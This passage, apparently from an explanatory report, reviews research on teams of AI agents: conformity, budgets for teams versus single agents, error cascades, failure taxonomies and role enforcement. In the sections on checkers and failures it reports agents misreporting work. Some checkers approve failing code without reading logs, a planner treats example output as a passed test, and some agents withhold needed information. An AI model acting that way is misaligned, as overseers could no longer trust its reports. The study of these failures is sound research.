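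The researchers tested 11 pairs of words on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, always with copies of a single model. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers could record how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulate thousands of agents from those probabilities. They checked that the simulations closely matched games between real agents.

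GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between the words "White" and "African" at the start of the game. But the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with group size, from about 60% for groups of three to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100, and practically all groups of 1,000. This can happen because only an agent's first choice is neutral. Its later choices depend on what it remembers, and it may be more likely to stick with one word than with the other.

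In other cases the group strengthened or even reversed a preference its members already had. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Results also differed between models whose agents started out nearly the same. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

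The agents were meant to agree, so settling on one word was not a mistake. Worryingly, though, tests of a single agent, or even a small team, could not have predicted which word a large group would choose. A company that tested three GPT-4o agents would have seen mixed results, but if it then deployed 1,000, they would all have done the same thing. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never agreed.

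### When it helps to be alike

Human organisations write style guides, train new staff and fix standard procedures because many tasks go better when everyone follows the same convention, even an arbitrary one. Agents may develop some shared conventions without that effort. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes agents that had to choose between two meaningless options and converged without any reward or instruction to do so. Dolan also reports that conformity allows agents to coordinate in very large groups.

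When eighteen agents independently pick the same branch name, the overlap is a nuisance if each needs its own branch, but it would be very useful if they had to meet on one branch without talking. Groups of models from the same family also did better than mixed groups when the task was to give matching answers.

Sameness also makes agents more predictable. A manager who has seen how one copy handles a refund request has a good idea of how the next thousand will handle similar ones. Flint and colleagues' results suggest that such predictions are most reliable when the copies work separately, because groups can behave quite differently from their members. Predictability can also hurt other people, since sellers that think alike may find it easier to keep prices high.

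### Exploring before agreeing

Keeping agents apart permanently would prevent conformity but also stop them from building on each other's discoveries. Park and colleagues found on ARC-AGI-3 that this can be a large loss. Lattimer and colleagues therefore changed when agents work on different ideas and when they work together.

One study tested three arrangements of GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78%).

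In the phased organisation, agents start by looking for several ways to approach a problem instead of developing the first promising one, which makes it harder for an early idea to take over. A team then checks each promising answer. Working together is less risky at this point because the alternatives already exist and the agents can look for specific errors in a proof.

The team of four solved five more problems than the independent agents, so working together did more good than harm even without phases. Adding phases raised the total by another five. With only 23 problems, the second improvement could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the overall rise from 8 to 18.

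Some mathematicians' prompts now include similar precautions. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), a paper about an optimisation method, includes a prompt for up to 64 agents. The prompt instructs the lead agent to start with very different approaches and not to tell most of the other agents which one is currently the favourite. The lead agent must also group the others by the mathematical idea they are using, so that a reworded idea isn't counted as a new one. If too many agents are using the same idea, the lead agent must move some of them to approaches that have had less attention.

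Pappu and colleagues found another method when they let agent teams improve their own way of working. In one of the resulting strategies, each agent first works out its own answer and states its assumptions and doubts. One agent then judges every claim that goes against the emerging consensus. To reject a claim, the judging agent must give specific evidence or point to a flaw in the reasoning, and the others can challenge its verdict.

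## Whether a team of agents beats one agent on the same budget

All of these methods use extra tokens, and one agent might do just as well with the same total number of tokens. Companies rarely face this choice with human teams, because one engineer can't work the hours of ten. But a company can either put ten agents on a problem or let one agent work ten times as long, and at the same price per token the two options cost the same.

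### Separating teamwork from extra attempts

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows how a team can seem to win through teamwork when it really wins through extra attempts. The example comes from an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 pairings of a model with a test. One answer from one agent was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a simple majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others' messages, was right 74.7% of the time. The team's gain over a single answer therefore has two parts:

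team − one answer = (vote − one answer) + (team − vote)

Having five attempts added 7.6 points (before rounding), and the debate took away 3.1.

The vote also used fewer tokens, because the debate included those five answers and everything that followed. A team has no advantage at its budget if another method does at least as well with fewer tokens. A team's win is evidence of good teamwork only if the other method had at least as many tokens.

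Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons a team had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared when the team was compared with several independent answers combined. Most of those 53 leads were small enough to be due to chance. In one of the nine studies, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* by Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), teams scored on average 0.7 points below a single answer and 4.1 points below a vote among five answers. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so these figures don't show how often teams fail in general.

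It is easy to give the rival too few attempts. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and after the first round each agent also reads its colleagues' latest messages. If *r* is the share of tokens in one independent attempt that goes on the answer itself, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of independent attempts:

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

With five agents, three rounds and an *r* of 0.2, a debate uses as much as 15 + 8, or 23, separate attempts. A vote among only five answers would be a much weaker baseline. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 separate attempts, and got 56.7% of 250 multiple-choice questions right. A vote among 16 separate attempts used 13,982 tokens and got 58.1% right, but the gap is too small to call a difference. All five debaters agreed on a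 wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never talked.

### Time is a separate budget

A customer may be willing to pay for more tokens if the work finishes tomorrow instead of next week. But Amdahl's law, described earlier, limits how much time a team can save. If a tenth of a software project has to happen in sequence, ten agents can finish it at most 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and a hundred agents at most 9.2 times as fast. The speedup stays below ten times no matter how many agents work on the project.

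Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law by changing how many of their twenty programming tasks depended on each other. In one version 18 tasks were independent, in another 10 were, and in the third 16 depended on other tasks. The law limits the speed-up from five agents to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively. The measured speed-ups were in the same order. Teams were typically about 2.2 times as fast as one agent on the version with the most independent tasks, and gained practically nothing on the version with the fewest. These speed-ups measure elapsed time, so they don't show whether the teams used their tokens well.

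A team can also be slower than one agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams scored higher than a single agent on a programming benchmark called ProgramBench, but they cost more. They took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as one agent when the lead agent stopped to wait for its four or five workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when the lead kept working.

### Kim and colleagues' 260 configurations

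Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The researchers, mostly from Google and MIT, used nine models, with three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. One Claude model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents.

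The teams had a lead with helpers, a lead whose helpers could also talk to each other, equals who debated, or agents who worked independently. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for two of these team arrangements.

| Benchmark | One agent | Lead with helpers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
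| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

On the Finance Agent benchmark, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, and a team with a lead agent and helpers succeeded 63.1% of the time. A team of equal agents that debated did nearly as well, and it beat the single agent by 9.2% on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.6% on WorkBench. Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, however, teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

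The agents' logs help explain the extremes. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a lead assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. On a question about a merger, by contrast, one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, and none of them needed to wait for the others.

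The independent agents did worse than one might expect because the harness only joined their outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote. The 70% loss on PlanCraft is therefore a poor guide to what independent agents can do when a test or a vote picks the best answer.

### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variation, only slightly more than the 36.0% explained by ability, tools and the number of agents, so the measures of coordination added little. But the full formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a formula using only the model's ability and 20% for guessing.

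How well one agent did alone was the most reliable guide to whether a team would help. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × single agent's score

where the score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The effect falls to zero at 0.040 ÷ 0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which is a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that more agents will make things worse.

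The 0.040 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so 45% is only a rough figure. It still correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, though each pairing used only 20 tasks. Two of the average results were exceptions to the threshold. Debating teams did better than one agent on WorkBench, where one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and teams with a lead did worse than one agent on Terminal-Bench, where one agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The journal article calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law.

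According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the abstract of the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 180 configurations in its first two versions and 260 in the third. The difference matches the 80 configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The third version and the journal article agree on the main results, including the 37.3%, 87% and 94% figures.

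The budgets were probably less equal than they appear. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of steps and report the same budget of reasoning tokens for every system. But single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token as teams with a lead agent, although both succeeded on about 46% of tasks, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams' gain on Finance Agent may therefore come partly from extra computing, while their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing because they occurred despite the extra computing.

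Communication between agents also used up much of the budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a lead took 28, and a team with a lead whose helpers also messaged each other took 44. From these averages, Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would take about 157 turns. On a fixed budget, that leaves each agent very little for its own reasoning, which the researchers expect to become a problem beyond three or four agents.

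### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues also report how much each arrangement amplified errors, taking a single agent as 1. The figure was 4.4 for a lead with helpers, 5.1 for the mixed arrangement, 7.8 for equals and 17.2 for independent agents. The researchers estimated these figures from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

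Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, which is only 1.18 times as many failures. Error amplification didn't predict success by itself once the formula included the other measures. It did more damage on tasks that a single agent already did well, and this result passed a stricter statistical test. A lead agent that checks its helpers' work probably catches mistakes, but the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 greatly exaggerates the effect on the final result.

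### One train of thought or several

The Stanford researchers Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that dividing up a line of reasoning can only lose information. Suppose one agent has read everything relevant to a question, and a team's last agent sees only messages written from that same material. Then

*I*(answer; full context) ≥ *I*(answer; messages)

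where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary may leave out a clue, but it can't contain a clue that wasn't in the original.

This holds for an ideal reader that makes full use of everything it has read. A real model can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, and a good summary might then help. The argument also doesn't cover helpers that run tests or search the web, because they bring in information the single agent never had.

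Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require linking several facts, such as when the university a certain author attended was founded. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, and ran the test with Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams.

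| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of workers | Debate | Independent agents and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With only 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason properly. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the best average, but by 5,000 its lead over debate was less than one point. Splitting the budget among several agents seems to hurt much more when the budget is small.

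The token limits were equal, but the agents didn't always reach them. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 250 tokens alone and about twice as many in a chain of workers. The single agent still did better. Of the 1,175 questions, it correctly answered 124 that the chain got wrong, while the chain correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other names, so it sometimes found an answer the single agent had missed, but it also strayed from the question more often.

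The chain of workers did better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random words, but the single agent stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* mentions this exception and notes that the study left out tasks that need tools.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a framework called BenchAgent to compare one GPT-4.1 agent with six published kinds of team on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. The single agent got 76.7% of 3,302 problems right, averaged over three runs. One team, EvoAgent, got 79.7% and beat the single agent in every run. The other five teams scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points lower than the single agent.

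Some of the losing teams did well on particular tests. A debating team gained 9.7 points on short programming problems but lost 2.0 points overall while using 1.39 times as many tokens. ChatEval, another team, gained 22.3 points on an instruction-following test but finished behind overall while using 4.34 times as many tokens. BenchAgent limits steps but not tokens, so here too the losses are stronger evidence than the win. An earlier version of *Do More Agents Help?*, from June 2026, put the five losing teams 2.6 to 11.3 points behind and treated EvoAgent's lead as within the margin of error.

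Dividing a job among a planner, a worker and a critic didn't help in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) either. With the same number of calls to the model, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference well within chance. With two to three times the computing, the team and the single agent tied.

### When agents can build on each other's progress

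Park and colleagues found large gains from communication on ARC-AGI-3, where agents have to work out the rules of a game by playing it, and each game has six to ten levels. Three Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that shared a directory solved 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Five agents that shared a directory solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team of three would have taken 13 independent agents (4.3 times as many), and matching the team of five would have taken 33 (6.6 times as many).

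The teams also used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, so comparing three with three or five with five does not compare equal budgets. The teams still had an advantage after accounting for this, since independent agents needed 3.8 to 4.9 times the team's tokens to solve as many games.

Nearly all of the gain came from a few games. Teams of five finished only 4 of the 25 games even once, though they got further than independent agents on 18. On the game LP85, single agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves still did far worse than the teams. But when five agents had to share one agent's usual number of moves, they never got past the first level, and a single agent did better.

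A small example shows why sharing can help so much. Suppose a task has two stages. Ann would need one hour for the first and five for the second, and Bob would need four hours and two. Working apart, each takes six hours. If Ann passes on her result after an hour and Bob does the second stage, they finish in three. In general, independent agents finish when the fastest one has completed every stage, while a team can use whoever is fastest at each stage:

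independent time = smallest of the agents' total times

team time = sum of the smallest times at each stage

This gives the team an advantage that grows with the number of stages, but only under generous assumptions. Agents must be able to tell when a stage is complete, hand it over without using any of the budget, and keep trying different things afterwards. If they all copy the same approach, a team of five may search no more widely than one agent.

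Park and colleagues saw this kind of relay in a task of packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most neighbours, but its program was too slow. Another read the suggestion and wrote a much faster version, and a third had the program count the sides of the rectangle as neighbours too. The best of 20 such teams scored 0.945. The best of 60 single agents with the same total hours scored 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894.

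The gain over independent agents disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Two communicating agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 52.5% for one agent and 62.4% for the better of two independent agents. The official check ran only after the agents had finished, so they often couldn't tell which partial result was worth copying. With no stages to pass on, the two formulas above give the same time. The independent agents also produced two finished results, the better of which counted, while the team produced only one. The test was small, so the difference of less than two points may be due to chance.

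### Counting vulnerabilities

Anthropic compared independent agents with a communicating team in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each independent agent searched an assigned part of the code. The team's 45 agents had identical instructions and a shared forum. They chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were real and new.

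With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, almost 13 times as many as the 21 the independent agents found. But the team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the team found 9.9 flaws, about three times as many as the independent agents' 3.2.

The team also searched a larger area than the independent agents, which Anthropic had confined to core directories. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those directories. Its rate is about 4.9 flaws per million tokens when counting only the flaws inside them but all of its tokens. Anthropic considers the team's rate comparable to the independent agents' rate once the area is the same.

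| Comparison | Independent agents | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core directories only | 3.2 | about 4.9 |

The freedom to look elsewhere was valuable, but it doesn't require teamwork, since independent agents could have had it too. A cleaner test would give independent agents 27 million tokens to search all of the code, then count the different flaws they found.

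The communication may still have been useful. Agents on the team built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the team missed nine that the independent agents found, so someone who wanted as many flaws as possible would run both. The team was still finding new flaws at a steady rate when the run ended. The search suits a team because if one agent misses a flaw, it doesn't spoil another's work.

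### Which tasks gain

The clearest gains came on tasks that agents could split into parts or whose partial results they could test. Financial research splits well because news, filings and operations are separate sources. The packing problem doesn't split this way, but every agent could use a score to check whether a new idea was better. Crafting in Minecraft was hard to split, and agents answering multi-step questions couldn't test their partial results. The self-organising teams described earlier also worked on problems without such a test, and extra computing explained about half of their lead.

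Tasks can also become too long for one agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a simple model in which an agent becomes more likely to fail at each step as its context fills up. Passing the work to a fresh agent clears the context but may lose something in the handoff. If a full context eventually adds more errors than a handoff does, splitting the work improves results on tasks beyond a certain length. Otherwise, splitting doesn't help at any length. Teams are therefore less useful with models that handle long contexts better.

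A low success rate for one agent also suggests that a team will help, though it is a weaker sign. *TeamBench* (2026), which Kim also worked on, found that teams helped when single agents struggled and hurt when single agents already performed well. But teams don't help on every hard task. Sonnet 4.6 teams never finished 21 of the 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, and five agents did worse than one when each had too few moves.

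Even when a team is the right choice, its structure matters. In ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues compared the same ten agents working as one group and as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, and which one was better depended on the task. Their mathematics prover also varied the structure, using phases to set when the agents worked together.

A budget may be better spent on a newer model than on a larger team. Park and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3 partly because it left room for improvement, and five copies together solved only 8% of the games. They note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the same benchmark.

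## How errors spread and roles break down

When agents split a job, they pass on their mistakes because one agent's output becomes another's starting point. The second agent often can't tell a checked fact from a guess. Researchers call it an error cascade when other agents accept a mistake and build on it.

### How one mistake reaches the final report

Suppose a team is writing a report on whether to buy a small company. It could go wrong like this:

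1. A research agent reads the company's accounts and writes in the shared notes that revenue is $40 million. That was last year's figure, and this year's is $30 million.
2. A second agent uses the $40 million to work out a fair price. The notes don't say where the number came from, so the agent treats it as settled.
3. A checker confirms that the report has every required section and that the tables add up. They do, because they all use the same wrong number.
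4. The lead agent copies the price into the summary.

The mistake has now affected the notes, the tables and the summary, so it looks better supported than it did at the start. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this with informational cascades among people, who often follow each other's choices instead of checking for themselves.

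*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a planning agent was trying to fix a bug in a charting program. Another agent sent it test output and noted that this was "just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the fix had passed.

### Twenty steps at 95%

If a job has *n* steps, agents get each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result, then

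chance that the job succeeds = *p*ⁿ

At 95% per step, a job with 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, the agents would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. If a checker catches and repairs a share *c* of the mistakes at each step, the formula becomes

chance that the job succeeds = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

A checker that catches half the mistakes raises each step to 97.5% and the whole job to about 60%.

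Both formulas assume that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes often aren't. Suppose agents make no mistakes on half of all jobs and get 90% of steps right on the other half. The average is still 95% per step, but 56% of the jobs succeed instead of 36%. Dependence can also lower the success rate, because a checker that is a copy of the worker may miss the same mistakes the worker does. If it catches only a fifth of them, the success rate is 44%. The formulas also leave out the chance that a later agent notices an earlier mistake.

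### Do mistakes spread or fade?

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through teams of different shapes, using a model much like those for epidemics. If an agent reads messages from *k* teammates who already rely on the claim, and each persuades it with probability β, then

chance that the agent adopts the claim = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. The table gives the values that best fit the observed spread.

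| Shape of the team | β | δ | Agents relying on the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Layers whose members also talk to each other | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| Central lead | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| No centre | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

Agents rarely gave up the claim after adopting it. A single teammate was least persuasive in the team without a centre, but by the formula three such teammates would still persuade a fourth 75% of the time. The figures apply to a claim already circulating, so they don't measure how often agents introduce one.

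Mistakes can also fade. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B revised each other's answers in 500 short chains. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, though factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Every agent saw the original question as well as the earlier answers, so it could check those answers against its own knowledge, whereas the agent that priced the company had only a number in the notes.

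### What goes wrong in practice

Cemri and colleagues made the first systematic record of how agent teams fail. Six experts read 150 transcripts, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the problems into 14 kinds, a scheme called MAST. Three experts then labelled 15 transcripts separately, revising the definitions as they went, until their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, did most of the labelling for the full set of 1,642 runs from seven ready-made systems for running agent teams.

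| Group | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is over (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the earlier conversation (2.8%), leaving the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
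| Checking | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In an example from the first group, an agent correctly explained that a maths problem about ribbon couldn't be solved because some numbers were missing, but its partner kept telling it to continue. In an example from the second, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username had to be in. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. In an example from the third, a team wrote a chess program and checked that it compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

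An agent working alone can also make the three most common mistakes, so MAST doesn't measure only poor teamwork. The figure for withheld information is probably too low, because someone reading a transcript can notice a missing fact only if they know the agent had it.

Cemri and colleagues also tested some fixes. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, and its product chief sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Clarifying the roles and letting only the more senior agent end a discussion raised ChatDev's successes on 32 programming tasks from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). Sending work back until the technology chief was satisfied with the reviews raised them to 13 (40.6%). On an easier coding test, the same two fixes gained less than two points. In another system, a better prompt improved maths scores by about five points. Splitting the work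 among three specialists helped with GPT-4o but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

### What newer models still get wrong

The models in these runs date from 2023 to 2025, but some of the failures persist. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents half the information for a puzzle that one agent could usually solve with all of it. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 32 kinds of puzzle. The weakest models lost about half their score when they had to work in pairs, and more capable models lost less.

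Failed pairs often invented facts, didn't ask their partner for missing information, never combined the two halves, or accepted answers without reworking them. Adding instructions against all four failures recovered about 38% of the lost score. Without the instruction to rework answers, the other three recovered only 10%. Without the one to ask questions, the rest recovered 18%. The margins of error are wide, but agents evidently can ask questions and recheck answers when told to.

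### Roles that agents can't leave

An agent told in its prompt that it is the checker can still rewrite the code, so *TeamBench*, from May 2026, enforces three roles with file permissions. The planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the code. The executor edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief. The checker decides whether the work passes. It can read the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs, but it can't run tests or change the code. The benchmark has 851 task templates, most based on real bug reports, and a script marks the results.

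Enforcing the roles with permissions did not significantly change the success rate, which was 40.5%, compared with 42.7% when only prompts set the roles. Permissions reduced role confusion among checkers but increased it among executors. Checkers tried to edit the code 72 times instead of 256, while executors did the planner's job 416 times instead of 261.

Requirements also got lost between planners and executors. The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in what the executors typed or got back from their tools. The second figure understates how much got through, since an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording. Ethical constraints could get lost in the same way.

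### Checkers that approve bad work

*TeamBench* found that checkers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the script's tests but rejected only 6.6% of those that passed. The approval rate for failing submissions was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some checkers approved work without looking at the logs, and others repeated the executor's claim that it was finished.

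A checker's approval was fairly weak evidence that a submission was good. About 28% of all submissions were good, compared with 43% of those a checker approved. Rejections were much more informative, since 95% of rejected submissions were bad.

These figures cover 1,083 runs and exclude another 942 that ended without a valid verdict. Counting those as rejections lowers the false approval rate to 22.3%. All three checkers were small models that had to judge the code without running it, so a stronger model with access to the tests might do much better.

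A checker can also damage good work. On one bug in Django, a web framework, the checker demanded an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a working test while adding it. Across 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, removing the checker raised the average score by 5.5 points. However, *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs from six models on 28 of the benchmark's tasks and found that removing the checker lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. Some of the difference may be because the average score includes partial credit, while the pass rate doesn't.

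### When a team helps

On the same 155 tasks, full teams did only 0.5 points better than a single agent on average, which could be chance. They gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst and 8.8 points on the next fifth, but lost 7 to 10 points on the rest. In one task that suited a team, a program in several languages wouldn't build, and only the requirements specified the correct file layout. The single agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. The team's planner passed along the correct layout, and the team got full marks.

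Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. An agent that does badly on a task partly through bad luck will tend to do better on any second attempt, and one that was lucky will tend to do worse. Luck did affect these tests, because in an experiment that mixed models from different companies, 29% of team-task pairings changed between pass and fail when the researchers repeated them.

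The comparison between models has a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 27.8% of tasks in a team and 7.8% alone, but it also passed 27.8% alone without the full requirements, so something other than a lack of teammates must have caused the lower score. The marking rules can also exaggerate a team's lead. Single agents often didn't write the final sign-off file, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's default marking but not in the Sonnet figures. In the reanalysis by *Global Coherence*, teams led single agents by 35.4% to 15.9% under the default marking. When missing sign-offs no longer counted as failures, teams led by 36.0% to 31.1%, which isn't statistically significant.

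### People under the same rules

*TeamBench* also reports 40 sessions in which 18 people did some of the tasks. Some worked alone, some with two agents, and some in teams of three with the same permissions as the agent teams.

| | Sessions | Median time | Median actions | Average share of checks met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 12 | 11 minutes | 6 | 80% |
| One person with two agents | 17 | 3 minutes | 2 | 79% |
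| Three people | 11 | 26 minutes | 39 | 60% |

Human teams spent much more of their effort passing information between roles. In 14 of 32 surveys, team members named missing information as one of the main things that hurt their result, second only to time pressure. People who worked with agents mostly approved and submitted what the agents gave them.

The human checkers weren't obviously better than the agents. They approved all 11 team submissions, although these passed only 60% of the script's checks on average. Respondents blamed a missed check in only four of the 32 surveys, perhaps because nobody had noticed one. The teams' lower scores don't show that people do worse together, since the three groups did different tasks and the teams' tasks were mostly hard.

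### Coordination as a separate skill

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that are good at a task are also good at doing it together. Their benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which three agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some jobs require two or three agents to act in the same turn. In others, one agent starts and another has to finish within a short time. Coordinated jobs are scored separately from ordinary progress in the game. The table gives both scores for the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum.

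| Team of three | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| People | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 nearly matched Gemini on ordinary progress but scored only about a quarter as high on coordination. Gemma, a much smaller model, progressed half as far as GPT-5.4 but coordinated better. All 13 models averaged about 6% of the total reward.

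The human team consisted of three of the researchers, who knew the game well and played this setting once. Their coordination score was barely higher than Gemini's, but they reached it in 455 turns of a game that can last 10,000.

When the agents couldn't send messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its ordinary progress fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Gemini used 36% of its messages to agree on timing, compared with 22% for Gemma 4 31B. Timing matters when two agents have to strike the same rock in the same turn.

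Tessera and colleagues also tried six mixed teams and compared each with the average of its three models when they played with copies of themselves. All six coordinated worse, by 3.3 points on average, though most made slightly more ordinary progress. Coordination also depended on which model took which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner, while the unmixed teams averaged 11.9. Most of these mixed teams played only ten games, so the exact figures are uncertain.

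Mixing models doesn't always hurt this much. In the puzzles that Sun and colleagues used, two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. Mixed pairs scored 0.71 to 0.76, which is worse than the GPT-5 pair but better than the average of the two same-model pairs.

### What human organisations do differently

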